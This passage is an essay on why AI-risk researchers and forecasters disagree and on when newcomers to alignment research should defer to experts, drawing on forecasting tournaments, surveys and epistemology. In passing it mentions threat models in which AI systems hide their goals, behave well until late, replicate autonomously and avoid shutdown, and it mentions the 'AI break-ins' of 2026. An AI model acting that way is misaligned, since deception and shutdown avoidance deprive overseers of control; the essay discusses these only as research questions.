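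Common priors are the condition that fails most seriously. Suppose one researcher starts at 90% on a threat model and another at 1%, and both see evidence that is ten times as likely if the threat model is true. If both update correctly, the first rises to 98.9% and the second to 9.2%. The second researcher would have needed evidence 99 times as likely under the threat model just to reach 50%. Sciences with decisive experiments produce evidence that strong, so it matters little where people start. Researchers arguing about systems that nobody has built lack such evidence, so much of their initial disagreement remains.

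### Whether sceptics have heard the arguments

A simpler explanation is that sceptics don't know the case for concern. Field (2025) tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by emailing 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The 111 respondents (about 10%) rated how well they knew eight technical terms and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

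Respondents' beliefs fell into two clusters. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to agree that future AIs won't have goals of their own, that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the other saw advanced AI as an agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation and control. The least concerned respondents also knew the least about safety research. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" at least fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

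Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. The evidence is modest. People who were more familiar with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with almost any goal would seek things like self-preservation, were less likely to believe that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Some of this correlation may also arise because people who already worry about AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary.

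Field's own experiment gives the idea little support. Participants read one of four short texts, assigned at random, and rated the statements again. One text was the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary of the case for concern, and another was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. But five minutes of reading is a weak test, and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey.

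Safety researchers made up 9.3% of respondents, or about ten people at most, and most came through a single fellowship. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Field's data therefore show a split among AI experts, with safety researchers mostly on one side. Leike and Yudkowsky would probably both belong to the "agent" cluster, and both know what instrumental convergence is.

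### Months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute gave people much longer to persuade each other. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, and the institute paid bonuses for persuasive arguments. The 169 participants, who were either experts on particular threats or superforecasters, estimated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

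Some participants blamed the format. One said he had often changed his mind in conversation but perhaps never in a comment thread, and another remembered waiting more than a week for replies. A reader pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusual.

People also may not hold such numbers firmly. When the institute asked members of the public to state extinction risks as odds instead of percentages, their estimates fell by six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute thought the wording had probably affected the tournament's forecasters less, since most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities.

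Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants were Bayesians weighing weak evidence about the distant future. They find it less puzzling if people were trying to confirm their views, and felt freer to do so when no result would soon prove them wrong. As evidence, they report that those most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. That pattern could also arise without confirmation bias, because someone who thinks the danger begins with superintelligence should expect little harm before it arrives. Their finding that the same people overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run is harder to explain without bias.

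By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table, based on the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
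| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons, the groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a rule of always predicting no change. The institute also found no significant correlation between a forecaster's short-run accuracy and their estimate of any long-run risk. A funder can learn from these results that the experts had a better sense of how fast AI was improving, but not which group to believe about extinction.

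### What would change their minds

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with a smaller group and a better format. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read background material, debated online and by video call, and searched for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. It defines existential catastrophe as human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse.

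That closed a fifth of the gap in percentage points. The concerned group's odds began about 330 times as high as the sceptics' and finished about 210 times as high. Even this change may not have come from argument, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the greater attention that the public and policymakers were paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

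Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the remaining disagreement. Different expectations for the next few years don't explain much of it either. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and change their estimates as much as possible. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like replicate autonomously and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of participants, the answer should narrow the gap on average from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 (about 5%).

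An example from the institute helps explain why a good crux does so little to reduce disagreement. A concerned participant at 25% finds a question with a 20% chance of a "yes". A "yes" would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and a "no" would raise it to 29.7%. Weighted by the chance of each answer, these estimates still average 25%, as they must for anyone who updates consistently. By her own estimate, she will probably move slightly further from the sceptics. The institute adds that if both sides could expect a single question to settle most of a dispute, they would already disagree less.

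The concerned participants' best cruxes were also mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. Evidence that would persuade one group might therefore not persuade the other. But both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds.

Much of the dispute was about timing. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a halving of the population or very low well-being, the median probability was 40% among concerned participants and 30% among sceptics.

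These dates reflected different views of how the world works. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that large mammals on most continents died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived, and was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. These differences are close to being different priors, and eight weeks of discussion could not settle which starting point was right.

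*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars in other fields who had run joint studies with their opponents. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars usually had new experimental results, while the AI forecasters mostly had each other's arguments, so it is less surprising that the forecasters changed their views so little.

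### The panels of 2025 and 2026

The institute now surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public repeatedly in a three-year project. The project's paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025), reports that only about half of the variation in experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between them. The other half is uncertainty within each expert's own forecast. A newcomer who sees only the best-known names arguing could easily miss this, because people who are unsure seldom argue publicly for a position.

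The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts the panel made between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, so superforecasters are no longer more sceptical than experts about harms of this size.

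The panel also considered a catastrophe in which AI leads to the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and at 10% if it is rapid. Some of the disagreement about catastrophe may therefore come from disagreement about how fast AI will progress. Observing actual progress will resolve that part, and has already resolved some of it, since AI has progressed faster than either group in the 2022 tournament expected.

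Even when AI progress speeds up, people who accept the same measurements of AI's research ability still disagree about what those measurements imply. That is why METR worked with the institute on a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, described in *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025). Two researchers can likewise see the same capability arrive and keep their old opinions about whether anyone can control it.

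### Hundreds of hours inside the field

These studies mostly compare people who worry about AI with people who don't. Disputes within alignment have been tested less formally, and Soares ran one of the longest tests. Over several years he spent very roughly 100 hours trying to converge with Christiano, 40 with Daniel Dewey, 30 with Nick Beckstead and 20 with Karnofsky, the last three of whom worked at Open Philanthropy. He tried ordinary argument, discussions with a facilitator, slow written exchanges and live written debate. None of these methods noticeably helped them resolve old disagreements faster.

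Soares concluded that trying to settle entrenched disputes between particular people isn't worth the time. He and Christiano hadn't converged much after all those hours, so he saw little hope for an extra hour with someone who knew less about his views. He also thought Christiano should probably see him as the entrenched one. Soares still recommends writing down one's beliefs, because arguments can persuade bystanders and sometimes expose weak points in one's own case. He thinks people from opposing schools can shift each other's views slightly by talking, but he no longer expects them to end up agreeing.

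The MIRI conversations, published discussions between MIRI's researchers and people who disagreed with them, produced a record that others could learn from. *Disagreements about Alignment* calls them a step in the right direction but an inefficient way to examine the field's foundations, and argues for more deliberate work on the disputes. In most sciences, researchers can leave a dispute about foundations alone, because experiments will eventually expose the weaker theory. Alignment researchers may not get a decisive experiment until somebody builds AGI, and by then it may be too late to use the result. They can also make steady progress within an agenda without learning whether its assumptions are true.

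The essay's aim is for researchers to agree on statements of the form "if this agenda succeeds, it will have helped to align AGI", a narrower goal than agreeing on the best agenda. It suggests that they publish their assumptions and invite others to criticise them. One of its examples is Stuart Armstrong's technical argument that observers could attribute almost any values to a person based on their behaviour. This argument challenged an assumption behind attempts to have AI learn human values by watching people.

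Soares's experience is only weak evidence against this proposal, because he was trying to change particular opponents' minds. An attack on a stated assumption can succeed even if the agenda's founder never concedes. A funder would have more reason to pay for such an attack, whose result she could read herself, than for another hundred hours of conversation between two people who already know each other's arguments.

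### How each camp reads the same events

The incidents and results of 2025 and 2026 did not bring the camps closer, as they should have if missing evidence were what kept them apart. The better behaviour of recent models encouraged Leike and Garriga-Alonso, but Hubinger thought it was weak evidence about the long-horizon danger, because in his threat model AIs behave well until a late stage.

Shared evidence can drive people further apart. Suppose a pessimist gives a threat model a 90% probability, and thinks today's models had a 90% chance of behaving well if it is true and 95% if it is false. When the models behave well, her probability drops only to 89.5%. An optimist starts at 10% and agrees on the 95%, but thinks the chance of good behaviour was only 30% if the threat model is true. His probability falls to about 3%. Both followed Bayes' rule, yet the gap between them grew from 80 percentage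 points to 86. To avoid this, they would have had to agree beforehand on what the threat model predicts.

Karnofsky and Soares tried to do that. Karnofsky proposed that Soares should change his mind if AI systems trained by roughly the methods of the time did really useful alignment research while still being silly in other ways, and everyone survived. The research would have to be about as impressive as the weaker papers on a list of existing work he provided. Karnofsky would move towards Soares's view if AI systems were often the lead authors of work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature* but still produced no such alignment research.

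Soares doubted that he and Karnofsky would get a clear signal, because he thought much of the alignment work that others found promising was hopeless. Karnofsky agreed that this was a problem. If AI wrote papers that impressed him but not Soares, he wrote, "we will both think events are vindicating" our views. So even a test they had named in advance could fail to settle their disagreement, because they might disagree about whether the event had happened.

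Dangerous behaviour leaves less room for interpretation than good behaviour does. The sceptics in the institute's collaboration said that theory rarely persuaded them but real demonstrations would. The AI break-ins of summer 2026, which Yudkowsky and Soares included in their review of the year, are closer to that kind of evidence than anything available in 2023. They still aren't the autonomous replication and shutdown avoidance in the sceptics' leading crux. Nor did they end the argument over what can be learned from current models, which Kokotajlo and Erdil were still having in late November.

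In a smaller example, forecasters on the 2026 panel drew different conclusions from Anthropic's voluntary decision to hold back its Mythos model. Those who expected early government restrictions on AI releases saw it as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived, while those who expected later restrictions argued that such restraint by companies would take the place of government action.

Individual researchers' views have shifted, however. Hubinger now worries less about misalignment from prediction alone, and Christiano sounds more worried than he did in 2022. People do respond to events, but in different directions, and the range of opinion is about as wide as before.

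### What an outsider can infer

Stubbornness on one side would explain why the conversations failed, but it wouldn't tell a funder which side to discount, because neither changed its mind. A person's refusal to change their mind is evidence for their view only if they would probably have changed it had they been wrong. If a sceptic would have ended at 0.12% whatever he heard, his final estimate is no evidence for his view. The same is true of a pessimist who would never have dropped below 90%.

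A researcher might excuse her stubbornness by saying that her opponents reject so much of her outlook that she has no neutral way to judge them. Christensen considers an extreme case in which someone challenges nearly all your beliefs, including your belief that you think reliably. He suggests that you may need to move toward the other person's view only as far as neutral considerations give you strong positive reasons to think that person is right. The tournament's participants did have some neutral evidence about each other, because both groups had answered the same 38 questions about equally well. That gives neither group much reason to dismiss the other.

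The missing-evidence explanation fits more of the findings. The forecasters understood each other's arguments, agreed on much that they could soon check, and disagreed most about what happens after AI far surpasses humans. Hubinger changed his mind when he saw a relevant result. If this explanation is right, an outsider should be ready to revise her credence and decide now what would change it. She also has to choose her own starting point. If she doesn't know whether to start from the slow pace of history or the fate of the large mammals, and weights the two groups' final medians equally, she gets about 10%.

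But missing evidence doesn't explain why so many people are sure. Someone who lacks the evidence to settle a question should be uncertain about it, whereas estimates of 95% and 0.1% are both confident.

Christensen describes an argument about philosophy that could account for this confidence, and says Hilary Kornblith presses it especially strongly. Reliable methods of inquiry tend to produce agreement, so if experts go on disagreeing about a field's important questions, they are generally not forming their beliefs about those questions reliably. A practitioner should therefore not be confident in her own answers unless she has some reason to think she is special. She can't use her record on the disputed questions as that reason, because her colleagues would say she got them wrong.

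The argument limits how far an outsider should trust a single expert. If researchers divide evenly among three incompatible accounts of the main danger, at least two-thirds are wrong. An outsider who picks a researcher at random and adopts their account has at most a one in three chance of being right, however persuasive that researcher is.

Disagreement supports a narrower conclusion about alignment than about philosophy. Philosophers have argued about some questions for over two thousand years, while alignment researchers have had a few decades to study a subject that keeps changing. Soares also observes that established researchers agree about most things they can test easily. So their disagreement is a reason to distrust their confident forecasts about superintelligence, but not their reports of what a model did in an experiment.

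Doubting the forecasters isn't a reason to think the risk is small, either. A 0.12% chance of catastrophe means near certainty that there will be none before 2100, and that figure relies on the same kind of untested judgment as the pessimists' figures. An outsider who distrusts such judgments has reason to avoid both extremes, which still leaves a wide range. The range may matter less for policy than it seems. One of the sceptics in the collaboration thought governments should respond the same way whether the chance that 60% of humanity will die is 1% or 25%, since both are far too high.

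## When a newcomer should defer

Someone new to alignment research can't check most of what she hears. She takes it on trust that a training method works as its inventors describe, that certain papers are worth reading and that models might one day hide their goals. Deference means adopting another person's judgment because it is theirs, without checking the reasons. In *Deferring*, Cotton-Barratt (2022) distinguishes following someone because you think they know better from following them because they are in charge or others expect it. Only the first kind affects what a newcomer should believe, since a junior engineer can run the experiment her manager asked for and still think it pointless.

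### Experts and gurus

Elga defines complete deference with the example of a weather forecaster. If you treat her as an *expert*, your probability for rain, given that hers is 60%, is also 60%, and the same goes for every other claim about the weather. Let P be your probabilities, P′ a set of probabilities the adviser may have, and H any claim in her field. Then

P(H | adviser has P′) = P′(H)

When you defer to a researcher, you adopt her probability for a claim once you know it. You trust both her information, which includes everything you know, and her reasoning from it.

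Now suppose you have secretly been seeding the clouds, and the forecaster, who doesn't know this, puts the chance of rain at 5%. You shouldn't copy her. If you still trust her reasoning, you should adopt the probability she would have if she knew about the seeding. Elga calls an adviser whom you treat in this way a *guru*:

P(H | adviser has P′) = P′(H | X)

A newcomer who knows something an expert doesn't can defer by giving the probability the expert would give if she knew it too. This may come up early on. Suppose a newcomer's supervisor gives a 30% chance that a new monitoring method will work, and overnight the newcomer sees it catch four deceptive models out of five. If the supervisor would go to 70% on seeing that result, the newcomer can defer entirely to her judgment and still answer 70%.

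Elga thinks complete deference is reasonable only in highly idealised cases. If your weather forecaster announced that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, you would conclude that she was crazy, so your deference to her was never complete. Even if a perfect adviser existed, you should not be certain that you could identify her. With real advisers you defer partially, in proportion to how likely you thought they were to be right before you considered the question.

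In a footnote, Elga credits Rich Thomason with pointing out a further problem. Almost any evidence could bear on the weather, so someone who defers to a forecaster about the weather may end up deferring to her about how to weigh any evidence. Almost any evidence could also bear on the chance of an AI catastrophe, so a newcomer who adopts a researcher's estimate of 60% also adopts the researcher's views on chip supply, corporate caution and international politics, subjects in which the researcher may have no expertise.

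Elga applies the same formulas to your future opinions. Suppose a newcomer gives a threat model 20% and expects to give it 60% after a year with a group that takes it seriously. If she fully trusts her future self's judgment, she should already give it 60%. If that seems wrong to her, she must suspect that the year would change her mind for some reason other than evidence, such as wanting to agree with her colleagues. Elga's example is Bob, who expects to be drunk at midnight and confident that he can drive, which gives him no reason to believe it now.

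### When the experts disagree

Suppose the newcomer knows that one researcher gives a threat model a probability of 90% and another gives it 10%. Treating someone as an expert in Elga's sense means adopting their probability once she knows it, so she can't treat both as experts. She could defer to just one of them, but she would first have to choose which, and the point of deferring was to avoid judging the dispute herself. Goldman's five sources of evidence about experts can help her choose, though in alignment they seldom clearly favour one person.

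The field may also be more divided than it looks to a newcomer. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 experts, reports that many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but that the interviewer met more opposition to such views than expected. Someone who first meets people with the traditional view could assume that everyone in the field shares it.

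A newcomer can still learn something by deferring to a divided field. If people who have spent years on alignment put the risk anywhere from 5% to 90%, she has little basis for putting it at 99.9% or one in a million. She can also trust much of what opponents agree on, such as Christiano and Yudkowsky's view that the first critical try has to succeed, or Leike and Hubinger's view that the field hasn't yet met the hard part. Opponents have reason to look for flaws in each other's claims, so their agreement deserves more trust than agreement among allies, though they can still share errors.

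### Strong modesty

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues for far more deference than this. Gregory Lewis, who was working on catastrophic biological risks at the time, holds that your credence in nearly any claim should follow the balance of opinion among your peers and superiors, with your own conviction counting for no more than that of one other peer. His rule of thumb is to find the people most plausibly expert on a question and believe them if they agree. If they don't, you should have little confidence in any answer, however convincing you find one side's arguments.

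Lewis asks what an outsider would think. Adam and Beatrice are peers who have argued at length about whether a tree is an oak. Adam is 80% confident that it is, and Beatrice is 40% confident. Oliver knows nothing about the tree except their estimates and that they are equally good judges. He should say 60%, and over ten thousand such trees he would do better with this method than by favouring either of them. Adam and Beatrice know as much about their reliability as Oliver does, so Lewis thinks they should say 60% too. If Adam then raises his estimate because the leaves look so convincing, he counts the leaves twice, since they were already his reason for saying 80%.

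When the other person knows much more than you, Lewis would have you adopt their view instead of averaging it with your own, just as someone who owns a sundial but can see an atomic clock should go by the atomic clock.

Lewis considers a person who picks a side in macroeconomics after "many months of careful study and reflection". An outsider looking at the divided profession would hardly change his view because one more amateur had joined a camp. Lewis concludes that the amateur shouldn't change her view for that reason either. If she objects that the experts are biased, Lewis asks why she would do better, since she may have the same biases and know less. He estimates that even the most admired contrarians are right more often than chance but still wrong more often than not.

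### Yudkowsky's reply

At about the same time, Yudkowsky objected that modest people ignore most of what they know about themselves. They place themselves in a broad class, such as people who believe their own reasoning is above average, and then expect to be right only as often as its average member. He thinks you should also consider which methods of reasoning you have practised and how well they have worked.

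His parody applies the modest rule to dreamers, who often believe they are awake. If a third of the moments when people believe they are awake occur in dreams, the rule implies a 33% chance that you are asleep now. But waking life differs from dreams in ways you can notice while awake, and you may use that evidence even though a dreamer might claim to have it too.

He also asks why modest people don't believe in God, as most of humanity does. Anyone who replies that believers' opinions deserve less weight is relying on their own judgment about whose opinions count. Lewis puts the probability of theism at about 10%, partly because believers didn't reach their faith independently of one another. He admits that weighing opinions this way starts to look like arguing about whether God exists. In alignment, a modest newcomer's answer would depend heavily on which experts they deferred to, because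 Field's survey found safety researchers far more worried than other AI academics.

Yudkowsky defers to particular people once he has evidence about their judgment. He once spent two months scripting a lesson on how to abandon sunk costs, although his colleague Anna Salamon wanted to improvise one and see what happened. The scripted lesson failed. Salamon had heard his reasons and still disagreed, so he concluded that he was no better than she was at telling which of them was thinking more clearly. After that, he was reluctant to contradict her. One reader concluded instead that they should both have asked an experienced teacher.

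### A newcomer with six months of reading

Suppose a newcomer has read about alignment for six months and thinks a certain threat model is 80% likely. Thirty researchers who have worked on it for years average 40%. If she gives her own opinion a fifth of the weight of one researcher's, she ends up at 40.3%. She could object that the thirty learned from one another, so they count as only about three independent opinions. That would take her to 42.5%, and even this gives her opinion too much weight, because she has read the same essays they have.

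Yudkowsky's approach wouldn't take her back to 80%. It lets her use what she knows about her own reliability, but after six months she knows very little about it. None of her predictions has come true yet, and she hasn't yet been proved right over a researcher who disagreed with her. Her reading hasn't given her anything like the overwhelming evidence that an awake person has of being awake.

Her position would be different if she had spent the six months rerunning experiments and found that a widely cited result disappears once she fixes a bug. Yudkowsky would have her use this discovery. Lewis would too, but he would give it less than full weight because most people who think they have found something the experts missed are mistaken. He recommends publishing it and seeing whether the experts change their views. Until they respond, she can treat them as Elga's gurus by estimating what they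 would believe if they knew about the bug.

Much of the dispute is therefore about how often an outsider can spot a field's mistakes. In the comments on his essay, Lewis says the immodest view requires both that experts are badly placed to find the truth in a fairly large number of cases and that people like Yudkowsky can reliably identify those cases. He thinks Yudkowsky's community has a poor record, with "one big win (re. AI)". That win concerns alignment, so a newcomer has some reason to listen to Yudkowsky about it, although noticing early that AI might be dangerous is different from predicting how it will go wrong.

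Lewis also suggests a compromise that suits threat models well. You work out for yourself how the considerations fit together, and defer to people who know about each one on how much weight it deserves. He mentions astronomers, who agreed with early rocket scientists about the acceleration space travel required but had no expertise in whether anyone could produce it. In six months a newcomer can learn to break a threat model into steps and take each step to the right specialists.

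### Keeping two opinions

If everyone always deferred, nobody would discover anything, and Lewis accepts this as a danger of his view. His remedy is to keep two credences, one "by my lights" and one all things considered. Many people call the first an independent impression. EA Forum's *Independent impression*, an entry on a discussion site for people trying to do the most good, defines it as a belief you form without deferring to others. The entry traces the idea to a blog comment by Rolf Nelson, who complained that there was no accepted term for what people thought "before they factored in the opinions of the others."

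Your impression can draw on other people's arguments, but not on the fact that they believe the conclusion. The philosophy paper *Six Roles for Inclination* describes someone who gets 3 for a maths problem and then finds 4 in the back of the book. They check their work several times and still get 3. They believe the answer is probably 4, but their impression is still 3. It would change if they found the slip themselves. Similarly, the newcomer could tell people that her impression of the threat model is 80% and that she acts on about 42%.

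People who publish only the estimate they reached after hearing other people's views make it harder for others to learn from them. In Lewis's example, Beatrice moves from 40% to 60% after hearing Adam's 80%. Charlie, whose own impression is also 40%, averages it with Adam's 80% and Beatrice's 60% and arrives at 60%. The average of the three initial impressions is only 53%. Charlie's figure is higher because it counts Adam's opinion once directly and half of it again through Beatrice.

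The error grows with the size of the community. Suppose one person has published a figure of 80%, and nine newcomers then join one after another, each with an impression of 40%. Each newcomer averages her impression with all the figures published so far and publishes only the result. The first newcomer gets (80 + 40)/2 = 60%, the second gets (80 + 60 + 40)/3 = 60%, and every later newcomer also gets 60%.

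| | Impression | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 80% | 80% |
| Each of nine newcomers | 40% | 60% |
| Average of all ten | 44% | 62% |

A funder who surveys these ten people will find that nine give the same figure, even though it matches nobody's own reading of the evidence. The first researcher's opinion makes up 55% of the average of the ten published figures, when it should make up 10%. If that researcher had started at 10%, the nine newcomers would each have published 25%. Everyone did the arithmetic correctly, but the funder could have avoided the error by asking each person for their own impression.

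Deference can also make a group worse at finding the answer. *Six Roles for Inclination* describes a team of five that answers logic problems by majority vote. Violet is right 90% of the time and the others 75%, and their errors are independent. If all five vote for their own answers, the team is right about 93% of the time. If everyone copies Violet, it is right 90% of the time. One player can copy her without changing the team's accuracy, but if two do, her answer always gets three votes and wins. Copying does better when the players tend to get the same problems wrong, for example if Violet fails only on problems that nobody else can solve.

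One reader of Lewis's essay ran a simulation, so far unpublished, in which people took turns guessing a cow's weight, each combining their own estimate with the average of the guesses so far. Individual guesses were most accurate at about 78% deference. But the more people deferred, the more slowly the crowd's average approached the true weight. A newcomer who wants to be right may therefore have good reason to defer heavily in private, but she helps others more by telling them what she would have concluded on her own.

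### What researchers tell newcomers

When Neel Nanda was entering the field, people told him to form an "inside view", meaning a model and argument that didn't rest on anyone's authority. He thought that before graduating he had to settle whether AI was dangerous and which agenda was best. He recounts in *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety* that the stress almost made him give up.

He now gives four possible reasons for forming your own views. He doubts that it leads to truer beliefs, because he could easily average the views of several smarter people who have thought about the question for longer. He agrees that it helps a community notice its mistakes, but wouldn't spend more than 5% of his effort on that. He cares more about motivation, since he struggles to work on something he doesn't believe in. He also cares more about the quality of his research, since the many small choices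 in a project depend on understanding why it matters. He tries hard to form his own views but defers a lot when making big decisions.

Nanda advises newcomers to ask researchers how their work reduces the risk, and to restate the answer in their own words until the researcher agrees they have it right. Before deferring to someone, he asks whether that person would find out if they were wrong. Mathematicians learn whether their proofs work, so he is reluctant to disagree with them, but he feels freer to disagree with moral philosophers. Alignment researchers would find out if they were wrong about their experiments, but not if they were wrong about superintelligence.

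He also reassures people that they can act before they have an inside view. PhD students take years to form their own view of one narrow area, and he thinks whether AI is an existential risk is a harder question than most thesis topics. *Concrete advice for forming inside views on AI safety* recommends aiming for a view of one's own domain. For example, someone working on interpretability needs a view on how to make progress in interpretability much more than a view on when AGI will arrive.

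Nanda has since changed his mind about his own agenda. By July 2025, when Wiblin interviewed him for a podcast, he was running an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and had gone from seeing a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". Someone who joined the agenda because of his earlier opinion would now need to reconsider, which is easier if they wrote down whom they deferred to, about what and when.

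Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, distinguishes between the accuracy of people's beliefs and the quality of their advice. He imagines that Yudkowsky's credences in his biggest claims are twice what they should be, such as 90% instead of 45%. That would be terrible for a forecaster, but a grantmaker who halved a project's estimated value would rarely reject it as a result, because the other uncertainties are so much larger. Ngo would therefore use a person's prediction record mainly as evidence of how good their advice is. A newcomer can halve a mentor's probability of doom and still follow his reading list. The distinction helps less when a decision depends on a threshold, as it did for Karnofsky and Soares. Ngo wrote *AGI safety career advice* for people who already believe that AGI safety is the best way to have a big impact, so it can't help anyone decide whether to defer on that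 belief.

People who want to work on the hardest theoretical problems get different advice. *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, which draws on tsvibt's experience of trying to solve them for about a decade, tells newcomers to assume that they already defer on many important questions, to find out which, and gradually to investigate those questions themselves. Background assumptions need the most attention because they determine what a person studies, and researchers can go for years without questioning them. tsvibt also says that asking "what even is alignment?" is often a way to avoid learning what others have found. The post recommends Yudkowsky's less mathematical writing and little else. That is an odd choice given the post's warnings, because a newcomer who followed the recommendation would get most of her background assumptions from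 one person.

Nanda and tsvibt disagree less than they seem to, because they have different jobs in mind. Nanda thinks an engineer or research assistant can do great work while relying on someone else's view of the agenda. A person looking for an approach nobody has tried can't rely on others in this way, because the people she would defer to haven't found it either.

### Conditions for deferring, and three decisions

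Deference is easiest to justify when the question can be separated from the field's other disputes, because you can then judge an adviser without first deciding who is right about AI. The case is stronger if the adviser has had feedback on similar questions, if a mistake would do little harm, and if studying the question yourself would barely change your answer. Six months of reading moved the newcomer above from 40% to 42.5%. If none of her decisions depends on those 2.5 percentage points, she could have deferred from the start and spent the time learning to run experiments.

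Newcomers still have some reason to study the question themselves. Fakhri (2021) points out in *How to Stand Your Ground in the Face of Moral Disagreement* that when a peer disagrees with you, you can improve your grasp of the question instead of revising your belief. He thinks this is easier for novices than for experts because it takes them less work. Two newcomers who disagree about what a paper found can read it, whereas two veterans have already done so. Such study helps a novice get ahead of other novices, but it doesn't make her the equal of an expert.

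| Question | Separable? | Feedback for advisers | Cost of an error | Value of her own study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did a model do in an experiment? | Mostly | Weeks or months | Usually low | High if she can rerun it |
| Is a threat model correct? | No | Almost none | Depends on what she does with the answer | Low at first |
| Which mentor or programme should she choose? | Mostly | Careers of former students | A few months | Moderate, after a few conversations |
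| Which agenda should she join? | No | Partial | Possibly years | Moderate, but slow to build up |

The first two rows concern what to believe. A newcomer should normally accept advice on how to train a model and experimental results that other teams have replicated. She shouldn't adopt any one researcher's credence in a disputed threat model. Her own study won't settle the matter soon, so she should stay near the middle of the field's range of estimates and record her own impression separately.

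A newcomer can defer more freely when choosing a mentor. Nanda did three internships in the year after he graduated, on mathematical theory, on fairness and bias, and on interpretability, knowing that he could still go into finance if none of them suited him. A bad choice would have wasted a few months. She should ask former students separately whether the mentor taught them to do research, so that they don't just repeat one another's opinions. She should also find out whether the mentor lets students reach their own conclusions. Cotton-Barratt warns that people who defer get less chance to test their views and so develop mastery more slowly. tsvibt advises mentors not to tell a student whose opinion to adopt on a key question, because doing so mainly teaches the student to defer.

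Even a good mentor may be wrong about which agenda will work, and the conditions for deference mostly fail on that question. Nanda imagines ten good researchers who all hold different views. He says a newcomer should give each view 10% credence, but will get more done by picking one researcher at random and working fully within that person's agenda. She can therefore join an agenda she doubts, and choose it based on her skills and the available supervision.

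A commenter on the forum post *Independent impressions* argues that people may do better work if they follow their own impression, because they find it more motivating, with an exception for cases where they have an incentive to do otherwise, such as a job offer to work on a fashionable agenda. A newcomer may reasonably take the job, but she shouldn't treat the offer as further evidence for the agenda, because the employer's funders may have relied on the same few researchers she has already listened to.

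Before a newcomer starts working on an agenda, she can write down her impression of it and what would make her leave. After two years among its supporters, she may find it hard to tell which of her opinions came from them.

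## Working on an agenda without being convinced of it

A newcomer who joins an agenda she doubts may spend years defending a theory she thinks is probably wrong. Good scientists often do this, though it can look irrational or dishonest. Fleisher's *Rational Endorsement* describes Ellie, an entomologist who studies a brightly coloured moth. Most of her colleagues think the colours warn predators that the moth is toxic, and Ellie agrees that this is the more likely explanation. But she decides to pursue a newer hypothesis, that the moths use the colours to signal to one another, because hardly anyone is working on it. She defends it for years in papers and discussions, while admitting outside work that she doesn't believe it.

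### What a researcher commits herself to

Fleisher calls Ellie's attitude "endorsement". A researcher who endorses a theory is ready to assert it in her field, feels obliged to defend it, reasons from it and plans her research around it. She stays committed despite a good deal of contrary evidence. She must also regard the theory as a live option, meaning she doesn't know it to be false, and aim to help her field's inquiry succeed.

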